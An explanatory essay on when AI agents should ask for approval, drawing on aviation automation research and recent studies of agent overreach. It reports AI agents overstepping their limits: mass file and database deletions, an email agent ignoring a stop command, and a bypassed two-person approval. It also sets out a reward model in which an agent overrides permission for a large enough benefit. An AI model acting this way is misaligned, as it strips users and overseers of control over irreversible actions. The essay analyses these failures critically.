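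A low rate of asking isn't always a fault, either. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) reward models for asking when a request lacks crucial information, and deduct four points out of ten if the question misses the most important gap. But they acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions. For those users c is high, and a benchmark that always rewards asking will penalise the behaviour they want.

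*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by stating in the prompt a penalty for each question and each word of the answer. The model could guess, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. After training on simulated conversations, a small model adjusted its behaviour to the penalties, including ones it had not seen in training. Prompting alone did not achieve this, even with step-by-step reasoning. So models can learn to weigh the penalty for asking, but somebody still has to tell them how much a particular user's time is worth. Answering several interpretations at once also works better for information than for actions, since an agent can't both delete a file and keep it.

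### When correction comes too late

In September 2026, a developer said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The details come from the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) recounts that the developer had told the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten such jobs had gone well, but in the eleventh, the test area contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the original files. When the agent cleaned up the test area, it followed the pointers and deleted the files they led to.

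The developer could not have stopped the deletion by watching, because the agent was deleting more than 450 files a second. It also destroyed the saved copies and history in Git, the version-control system programmers use to recover earlier work. The agent did report the mistake, but only after the deletion had finished and could no longer be undone locally.

A clarifying question would not have helped, because the agent had the right goal. Asking for confirmation might not have helped either, since a developer asked whether to clear out a test folder would probably say yes. The agent got L wrong because it mistook the original files for disposable copies, so it would have gone ahead even if it had done the ask-or-act calculation correctly.

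*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes that when nobody is available to answer a question, developers should limit an agent to reversible actions, for example by running it in an isolated environment with saved snapshots. Actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders should need explicit approval. The developer's test area was meant to be isolated, but the isolation failed because of the pointers. A backup the agent couldn't alter would have kept the loss small despite the agent's mistake about the folders. The equivalent for the inbox is a trash folder that the agent can move messages to but can't empty.

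## How well people judge requests for approval

Requiring an agent to get approval before it deletes anything protects the user only if they can tell a good request from a bad one. Aviation researchers have studied this arrangement as management by consent, in which the automation does nothing until the operator explicitly approves. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator stops it. An inbox agent works by consent if it proposes archiving 2,300 newsletters and waits for a "yes", and by exception if it archives them and shows an undo button. The helicopter's displays also worked by exception when they rearranged themselves.

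*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, and the reason pilots gave most often was control. They leaned more towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little. That makes sense if hurried approval is worth less, as experiments suggest.

### Approving a clearance

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in.

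Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, as when a controller tells the crew to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an undesirable way.

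Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers delete every altitude restriction for the descent because they may no longer apply. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots often miss the deletion because they mostly check the instruments for the effects they expect, and they don't expect this one.

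A user approving an agent's request could easily do the same. Someone who approves "archive the newsletters" will probably check that the newsletters are gone, but has less reason to check whether the agent also unsubscribed them from a supplier's billing notices.

Trust also affected detection. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), which appears to cover the same experiment, found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts, presumably because a pilot who assumes the controller is right won't look for a mistake in the clearance. Low trust in the automation also contributed, so distrusting it did not make pilots better at checking it.

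Olson's 2001 review also describes a 1999 simulator study in which one system loaded clearances into the flight computer and autopilot automatically. This saved pilots the work of entering clearances by hand, but it also removed a step that had made them look at the numbers. Pilots who used the system knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or did the wrong thing, such as troubleshooting an autopilot they assumed was faulty.

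### When the automation acts first

Under management by exception, nothing prompts the operator to check. Olson cites simulator studies in which pilots who had delegated a task often monitored it too poorly to catch problems. In one study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

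The operator also has to be able to stop the action. In 1994, an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan when the copilot accidentally engaged the autopilot's go-around mode. The autopilot trimmed the nose up to climb while the pilots kept trying to land. They couldn't work out what the autopilot was doing, and its design at the time didn't let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A software agent can also act too fast for anyone to stop it, like the coding agent that deleted a developer's live project files.

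These cases show how each arrangement fails, but they don't compare the two. The closest comparison is the experiment by Vogl and colleagues, in which aviators' trust and understanding improved when they could decline a change, but a pilot who feels better informed can still accept the wrong offer.

### Advice about a storm

Experts can also accept bad advice after looking at the alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to decide whether and how to reroute each of four flights, mostly because of storms. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten could only sketch routes on a map, and a computer then calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools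 and saw a suggested route as soon as each case began.

In the third case, the computer's suggestion was deliberately poor. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, between two severe thunderstorms that could grow together. One of the ten pilots who only sketched chose that route, compared with three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who received one automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance.

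The pilots' behavior before choosing is more informative. Nine of the ten who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them rejected a western route because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight, saw no other option, and went back to the computer's route. They showed no sign of considering what would happen if the forecast near the eastern route was wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

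The first case suggests why sketching helped. Pilots who drew their own route had to zoom in on the point where their route passed close to a storm, and six of the ten left a wider margin than the computer did. In each of the other groups, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, usually after looking at it on the national map. All the routes were acceptable, but the pilots who sketched had looked closely at the place where a forecast error would matter most.

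In the second case, four of the ten pilots who only sketched routes went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes, 19 went north. So the pilots benefited from the computer's good advice, but some couldn't recognise its bad advice. Layton and colleagues did not vary time pressure, so haste doesn't explain the differences between the groups.

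They suggest that the computer show its best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to compare the routes. They also warn that pilots might fixate on the options offered and miss a better one. An inbox agent could similarly ask whether to archive the newsletters or label them, which would make the user think about the difference, as a yes-or-no request does not.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

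Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested requests for approval with people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 participants in the United States supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and the tasks that followed it. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

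Each participant used one of three permission designs:

- With per-action approval, the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant.
- With user-written rules, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

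| Design | Participants | Requests each person saw | Overreach blocked | Overreach requests approved | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment. Among participants assigned at random, the gap with per-action approval was 25 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules.

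The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked for approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Broad categories explain some of these choices. The day included both necessary and unnecessary spending, so "never" would have blocked an airport ride the user needed. The assistant had no legitimate reason to read private information that day, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it. That was reasonable, since they couldn't know in advance what the assistant would request. However, when it asked to read private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed.

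Some participants also went against their own earlier answers. Before the day began, everyone had judged a few example actions. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group had said "never" to an overreach action but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. In 24 of those cases, the participant later approved the action.

People with rules approved each of the seven overreach actions more often than people in the other groups. For example, 48% of them let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, compared with 21% of those who had to approve each action. Part of that difference arises because anyone who had chosen "never" wasn't asked. But the 20.1-point gap includes all seven actions for every participant, even actions that a rule blocked, so this filtering can't explain it.

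Haste doesn't seem to explain it either. People with rules took about nine seconds per request, and people who approved everything took about eight, although some of the extra second may reflect harder requests. Perhaps having written rules made people assume that any request they saw already complied with them. Yan did not record why people approved requests, so this is only a guess.

Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, and a participant might have welcomed such an action. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which sounds helpful. Reading private messages and deleting a file permanently are harder to excuse, and about a third of the people who approved every action allowed each of those. No real money or data was at stake, which may have made people more permissive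 than they would be at home.

If the approvals were mistakes, they greatly reduce the benefit of asking. In the off-switch calculation, deferring to the user yielded 6 − 8r, where r is the share of bad actions the user approves. Raising r from 40% to 67% lowers the yield from 2.8 to 0.7. Participants might not have noticed such mistakes, because they reported high control under all three designs.

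Yan suggests showing users, before they choose "ask", how many decisions that rule would send back to them. Software could also turn repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has approved several times but still asking about new ones. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This is management by exception with a delay, so it helps only if the user is watching.

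### Why per-action approval may not last

Per-action approval blocked the most overreach, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work over months of use. People who were asked to approve each action spent less than two and a half minutes deciding, in a single session, with an interface they had never seen before. They had no time to develop approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them. Even so, they approved 40% of the overreach.

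The mix of requests was also unusual. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants met a bad request every few clicks. If an agent made 50 requests a day and one in 200 was bad, the user would see a bad one about once every four days. At eight seconds each, the requests would take nearly seven minutes a day, almost all of it spent approving things the user wanted. Users would learn that reading the request rarely matters.

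Yan's participants also had nothing to do but supervise the assistant. People usually delegate their email so they can work on something else, and they pay less attention to a request that interrupts other work. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more conflicts under time pressure even though they were trained to check clearances.

Developers could measure fatigue from their own records, but a high approval rate wouldn't be enough to show it. If one request in 200 is bad, a user who reads everything and refuses every bad request approves 99.5%, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. To tell the two apart, a developer would need to know which requests were bad, for example by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the user ought to refuse. The developer could then check whether the same users refused fewer of these tests in their sixth month than in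 their first week. Decision times would also help, because half a second is too short to read a paragraph-long request.

Standing rules might do better over a longer period than they did in one simulated day. Participants wrote their rules once, so Yan expects the time saved to accumulate as the number of actions grows. But the saving depends on people choosing "allow" or "never", because an "ask" rule keeps producing requests and could cause the same fatigue as per-action approval.

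### Software that reviews the requests

Automated review is meant to prevent fatigue by showing people fewer requests. In Yan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed each of the 18 actions in advance, using the participant's task and the context but not the labels that marked an action as overreach. It allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant.

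The model made no dangerous mistakes on this small set. Every overreach action that went through had been referred by the model to a person, who approved it. Blocking all ten referred actions would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the eleven necessary actions. The request used the same neutral description as in the other two designs, so the participant could not see why the model had referred the action. Wording such as "your task doesn't seem to require this" might have led to more refusals, but the experiment did not test it.

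Eighteen actions are far too few to estimate how often a reviewer would miss something, and none of them came from an attacker trying to fool the reviewer. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. According to Yan, Claude Code already offers automated review alongside "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules, and OpenAI's Codex combines approval settings with fixed policies and a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach.

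When a user writes a rule in ordinary language, such as "never delete anything", software has to work out which of an agent's tools the rule covers. Yan built a program that judges this from each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and tested it on 120 tools that three people had labelled by hand. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. When the program instead sent its least confident judgements to the user, the share of tools it wrongly allowed fell to 11% and unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Most of the dangerous errors remained because the program had made them with high confidence. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous or high-risk, so the error rate on ordinary tools may be lower.

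Whether a person or a model judges the request, separate software has to hold the action back until the answer arrives. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. She had asked for management by consent, but only through an instruction that the agent could fail to follow.

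### Complaints about agents that asked too little

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of delegation in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, and to sort each failure into one of 23 categories. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

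In 276 of these, the agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 81, it had asked when it should have gone ahead. Users therefore reported too few requests for approval about 3.4 times as often as too many. In another 498, the agent had done work outside the task, which is closer to the overreach in Yan's experiment.

These are counts of complaints, so they don't show how often agents make either mistake. People post about what annoys or alarms them, so they are probably more likely to report a deleted database than an unnecessary question. Most of the posts came from communities for programmers or people who run their own models, and nearly half of the posts that described a failure came from a single forum about Claude. Averaged across categories, the language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found, so the posts probably contain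 more complaints than it counted.

Mittal and colleagues checked the Reddit counts against a survey of 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five kinds of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). The counts of 276 and 81 are therefore evidence that both problems occur, but their ratio is little help to a developer setting an agent's threshold for asking.

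The survey helps explain why the ratio is hard to interpret. Participants rated unnecessary requests as a minor problem (1.9 out of 5 for severity) and considered acting without permission more serious and harder to notice. The greater severity probably leads to more complaints, but users can't complain about an action they never noticed. Unnecessary requests may also go unreported, because someone used to clicking "yes" may no longer think of them as a failure.

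## Why knowing a user's goal does not give permission to act

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an AI agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. By the time the agent gives her a list, it has also archived several threads and deleted a few messages. Emily checks at once and finds that the deleted messages were promotions, so she has lost nothing important.

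Whether the agent did anything wrong depends on three separate claims:

- Emily wants the outcome, an inbox without old promotions.
- Emily would welcome this means, in which the agent deletes them without showing her first.
- Emily has authorised the agent to delete them.

The agent was right about the outcome she wanted, but it may have been wrong about how she wanted to reach it. She might have preferred to read the list first, or to archive the messages instead. Even if she is glad that the agent saved her the trouble, correctly judging her preferences did not give it permission to act, because she had asked only for suggestions.

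Even if an agent gets better at guessing what its user, Emily, wants and would welcome, it is authorised to act only if she has done something to permit it, such as giving an instruction, choosing a setting or approving a request. She can also authorise something she turns out not to want. If she tells the agent to delete every message older than a year, and one of them is a reference she needed, she will regret the deletion, but the agent had her permission.

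An AI agent has to infer some of what a user has authorised. Someone who asks it to book a flight, for example, has presumably allowed it to give the airline their name. The limits can be hard to place. In one test, a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier, with a short memo. A human annotator thought this went beyond the request, but a language model judging the same run did not. In such cases, the evidence of what the user authorised is what they asked for and what the task requires. The fact that they would probably like the result is a different kind of evidence, and Emily's case shows how it can mislead.

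Zhang and colleagues argue that overreach damages trust even when it does no other harm, and that people may have to answer for what an agent does on their behalf at work. A more practical objection is that if the agent deletes messages whenever it is confident, asking for suggestions does not protect Emily when the agent is confident and wrong.

### An instruction the agent lost

Something close to Emily's case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. Yan cites her inbox as an example of an agent ignoring "confirm before acting". In posts on X, Yue wrote that she had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a summary to make room for more.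 By her account, her instruction was lost when this happened, and the agent began deleting emails. It kept going after she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the computer it was running on.

Yue may well have wanted many of those emails deleted. The agent could understand her goal and still overreach once it lost the instruction that limited its authority. An agent can often infer a user's goal from the contents of an inbox, but it can't learn from them that the user wants to approve each deletion.

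*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One is "boundary violation", in which an agent reaches or acts beyond what users understood they had delegated. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes, then reported that it had acted without permission. The same year, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person approval required for live changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

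The Kiro case shows how easily access can be mistaken for permission. The engineer's credentials gave access to the system, but the company required two people to agree before anyone changed it. Wang and colleagues found all 12 kinds of failure both when users took part in each step and when agents worked largely alone, so involving a user didn't rule out any of them. However, public incident records can't show how common each kind is.

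### How often agents overstep in tests

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure overreach separately from harm. They began with 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. For each, they wrote a contract specifying the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would exceed the user's authorisation. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks.

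In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code. An evaluation that checked only whether the agent found the fix would count this as a success.

The test environment left the forbidden action technically possible, to test whether the agent would refrain from it. The agent could finish the task without overreaching. A simulated user was available throughout but replied only when the agent made contact.

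The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Overreach was about as common in runs where the agent completed the task (19.1%). The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

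Two other comparisons help explain why the agents overreached. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would do direct harm, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs where it would and 20.8% where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. In 87 other pairs, they overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The ordinary pressures, which defences against attackers would not remove, included vague instructions, an approved route that took more steps than a shortcut, and an inbox's worth of material in which an early restriction could get lost.

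Zhang and colleagues designed their tasks to tempt agents into overreach, and everyday requests may do so less often. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them is therefore too strong. But they counted only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so they could have missed others. A human annotator agreed with the automated judge about overreach in 97 of 100 runs.

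Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overreach were still about 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user.

This doesn't show that asking prevented the overreach, because the agents chose when to ask. Suppose that half of the tasks have an obvious limit and agents overreach in 8% of them, while the other half have a blurred limit and agents overreach in 30%. Suppose also that agents ask more often when the limit is obvious, in 47% of those tasks compared with 17% of the blurred ones. Even if asking had no effect, agents would overreach in about 14% of the runs where they asked and 21% of the others, which is nearly the gap in the benchmark.

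Asking may still help, since an explicit refusal from the user would probably stop an agent at least sometimes. To measure the effect, researchers could make agents ask in a random half of runs. They would also need real users, since the simulated user was always available, never tired of questions, and had instructions to refuse any overreach the agent proposed.

### Allocations the crew approved beforehand

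Designers of cockpit associates recorded authority to act separately from inferences about the crew's goals. In the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a designer entered the pilots' preferences and the crew's approved ways of dividing each task into a database before the mission. Miller and Hannen call these approved divisions "legal". When a task such as the spot report was coming up, the software scored only the legal options.

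In that calculation, a preference changed an option's score, while a limit removed the option. Suppose the software gives a score of 3 to leaving the report to the copilot, 6 to sending it with the copilot's approval and 8 to sending it alone. If the pilots strongly prefer approval, that might raise the 6 to 7, and the software would still send the report alone. If they have removed sending it alone from the list, the software asks for approval, even if sending it alone would have scored 80. The software could use its estimate of what would help the crew to choose among the options the pilots allowed, but not to add one.

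The task buttons and the settings page had different functions, and neither could add an option to the approved list. When pilots rated the aid in 1998, the list was still only a design, unlike the buttons and the settings page.

Miller and Dorneich report that associates could operate communications, sensors, flight controls and even weapons with the operator's permission. They also recall that most associate programmes faced cautious, mistrustful pilots and made design decisions to accommodate them. Setting limits in advance was therefore partly a way to get pilots to accept the associates.

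### The six levels of PACT

The British Cognitive Cockpit had a fuller scheme called PACT, for pilot authorisation and control of tasks. Taylor and colleagues give these levels:

| Level | What the computer may do | What the pilot controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, At Call | Give advice if the pilot requests it | Everything |
| 2, Advisory | Give advice unprompted | Whether to accept the advice |
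| 3, In Support | Give advice, and act if the pilot authorises it | Whether to accept the advice and authorise the action |
| 4, Direct Support | Act on its advice unless the pilot revokes the action | Whether to revoke the action |
| 5, Automatic | Perform the task by itself | Whether to interrupt |

Level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. Each task had its own level, so a pilot could let the computer release flares by itself but only advise on a new route. Pilots could set the levels as standing defaults or while planning a mission, and change them in flight by voice, touch screen or switches on the throttle and stick.

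The computer could change a task's level under rules the pilot had agreed to. In the demonstration, the release of chaff, the metal strips that confuse enemy radar, started at level 5. Under conditions set out in the contract, such as having less than 30% of the chaff left, the level could drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The pilot could look up these conditions. The computer therefore had the most freedom while chaff was plentiful, and the pilot could take more control when a wasted release would matter more.

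The computer could also change a level based on what it inferred. In one storyboard, a pilot has escaped two missiles with a damaged aircraft and too little fuel. The pilot keeps looking down at the route display, shows signs of stress and doesn't respond to some of the computer's advice. The computer infers that the pilot's capacity has fallen and raises flares and electronic countermeasures from level 3 to level 4. It lowers evasive manoeuvres from 3 to 2 because fuel is short. When the pilot asks why the levels have changed, the display gives reduced pilot capacity as the reason.

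PACT let an inference about the pilot expand the computer's authority, but the pilot had agreed beforehand to the conditions and to how far the level of authority could move. The inference could still be wrong, so a pilot who was merely concentrating could lose the right to approve each countermeasure, though not the right to revoke it. Taylor and colleagues expected the pilot to show only weak signs of the most dangerous kind of disorientation, in which the pilot hasn't noticed anything wrong, and planned to rely mainly on the aircraft's position and movement.

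In the demonstration, a Royal Air Force test pilot repeatedly flew parts of the storyboard, including the automated defences and the change of route. The responses to disorientation were only analysed and walked through step by step on the storyboard. One pilot's successful runs show that the levels could work together in a demanding mission, but they can't show whether pilots would choose sensible contracts or notice when a level changed.

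### Graded help from an associate

Brand and Schulte's helicopter associate first points out a neglected task (stage 1), then simplifies the work (stage 2), and takes the task over only as a last resort (stage 3). It does not intervene if the crew are already dealing with the problem and can cope. Otherwise, it estimates whether they could handle the problem along with their other work. If they could, it only points the problem out. To simplify the work, it can offer a button that carries out a proposed solution (stage 2a) or raise the level of automation (stage 2b).

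In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off near approaching enemy troops. The pilot had not completed the after-takeoff checklist, which would have switched on the aircraft's electronic defences. The associate estimated that takeoff and navigation were already overloading the pilot, so it completed the checklist itself. The pilot rated it 6 out of 7 for being supportive and 5 for making clear what it was doing.

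In another case, a commander forgot to send a drone to scout the next part of the route. The associate had a planning program propose the missing task, then itself accepted the proposal because the matter was urgent. The pilot found this very helpful. But a confirmation step doesn't protect a person's authority if the software can give the confirmation, as it could here.

Unlike PACT, this scheme ties authority to the designers' rules about risk and workload. In the simulator trial, pilots judged the type of intervention appropriate in 93% of cases and the timing appropriate in 78%. In 11%, they thought the associate had taken away too much work. These are good ratings for rules that each pilot had not set for themselves, but they come from missions in which everyone shared the aim of keeping the helicopter intact.

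*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter limit in its design for an assistant called CODA. CODA has three modes. It can monitor and inform, recommend an action and wait for confirmation, or start an action and notify the controller, who can veto it. Traffic, workload and signs of the controller's mental state influence which mode applies. But the task of keeping aircraft apart stays with the controller in every mode, however overloaded the controller seems. Veyrié and colleagues developed these limits in workshops with controllers, and their paper doesn't measure how CODA affects performance.

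### When there is no time to ask

When a fighter is diving towards the ground, there may be no time to ask the pilot for confirmation, and the pilot may be unconscious. Taylor and colleagues report that researchers had been considering a "safety net" for such cases since the late 1980s, in which the computer would take control until the pilot recovered. Pilots accepted the idea only guardedly, and the need to override their authority "proved hard to sell". Yet disorientation accounted for about a fifth of the US Air Force's most severe accidents between 1991 and 2000, with 60 deaths.

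The US Air Force began equipping F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to clear the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up hard without waiting for approval, then returns control to the pilot.

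The system's designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The system must not endanger a safe aircraft or interrupt deliberate low flying. Because preventing a crash comes third, the designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes in order to avoid unwanted interventions. For the same reason, it acts late, when a pilot who is awake and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up already. The pilot can override a recovery or switch the system off.

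In 2016, a student pilot training in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the system pulled the F-16 out of its dive while the instructor was still telling the student to recover. By 2019, Lockheed Martin, one of its developers, credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and the count has since risen. This is much stronger evidence than the other schemes have because it comes from operational aircraft, but a count of rescues doesn't show how often the system intervened unnecessarily.

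An automatic ground-collision avoidance system hardly needs to infer the pilot's goal, since almost no pilot wants to hit the ground. Its permission to act comes from the air force, which authorised one manoeuvre, under one narrow condition, before the flight. An unconscious pilot can't use the override, so that earlier authorisation is the only one in the cases where the system matters most.

There is also a good case for letting the aircraft pull up without asking the pilot first, because waiting for an answer would destroy nearly all the value of the recovery, while an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. An email agent could similarly have standing permission to hold a suspicious payment for an hour. It should ask before deleting old messages, because they will still be there when the user gets back.

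### Authority as part of the reward or as a limit on it

An assistance game has no separate term for permission, and one answer is that it doesn't need one. The reward the assistant tries to maximise can depend on how something happens as well as on the result, so it can include how much Emily minds an agent acting without asking.

Suppose deleting the promotions is worth 2 to Emily if she wants them gone, a wrong deletion loses 10, and the agent is 95% sure she wants them gone. Deleting without permission yields 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 on average. Suggesting the deletions yields 1, because she still has to do the work. An agent that ignores permission would therefore delete them. If the agent also subtracts 1 for Emily's dislike of being bypassed, deleting yields only 0.4, so it sticks to suggestions.

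This approach handles exceptions without a long list of rules. An agent could learn that Emily doesn't mind it filing receipts but strongly objects to it writing to her clients. It could also act in an emergency nobody had foreseen.

But a large enough benefit outweighs any finite penalty. Suppose the agent decides that the promotions are burying urgent mail, so clearing them is worth 5. Suggesting now yields 2.5, but deleting yields 0.95 × 5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.25, so the agent deletes them. That may be a sensible exception, or the agent may have overestimated the benefit. In this model, even a refusal is only evidence about what Emily wants, and the agent could discount it if it thought she had made a mistake. Normally, though, her authority means that a refusal settles what the agent may do, even when she is wrong.

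The other answer is to make authority a separate constraint. The agent estimates the reward as before but chooses only from the actions its user has permitted:

choose the a in P(h) that maximises E[R(s, a; θ)]

Here P(h) is the set of actions permitted given the history h of the user's instructions and approvals, and E is the average over the agent's beliefs about the goal θ. The agent can't choose a deletion outside P(h), however valuable it thinks the deletion would be. The list of approved allocations in the helicopter worked the same way.

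Something still has to decide which actions belong in P(h), and instructions in ordinary language leave gaps. Reading them narrowly blocks useful work, while reading them broadly lets the agent overreach again. For example, an agent that may not delete messages might instead create a rule that sends them to a folder nobody opens. A system that maximises reward within its permissions also has an incentive to seek wider ones, perhaps by describing its requests favourably.

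A constraint against acting without permission is mathematically similar to an infinite penalty for doing so, but the two differ when the agent is unsure whether it has permission. Under an infinite penalty, an agent that was 99.9% sure it had permission would still never act. A workable constraint needs a rule for what counts as permission, such as a setting or a recorded approval.

The constraint seems better for actions that are hard to reverse. An agent that makes exceptions relies on its own estimates of benefit and risk, and the constraint exists partly because those estimates may be wrong. Software outside the model can also enforce a constraint after the model has lost the instruction, which would have helped Yue. The reward approach suits smaller matters within the constraint, such as how often a particular user likes to hear from the agent.

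### Authority rules in developers' specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and in both, an instruction's authority depends on who gives it. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which the company's rules outrank the product developer's instructions, and the developer's outrank the user's. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives different degrees of trust to Anthropic, to the businesses that deploy Claude and to users. In both documents, an instruction inside an email or web page has no authority by default. An inbox agent should therefore treat the words "forward this to everyone" in a message as information about that message rather than as an instruction to follow.

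They differ more in how they limit an agent's independent actions. Since 2025, the Model Spec has included rules for working within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope can cover which subgoals an agent may pursue, what side effects it may cause, and how much time or money it may use. Such a scope is fairly close to a PACT contract, although it may be partly implicit. Under such a rule, Emily's agent should have stopped at the list.

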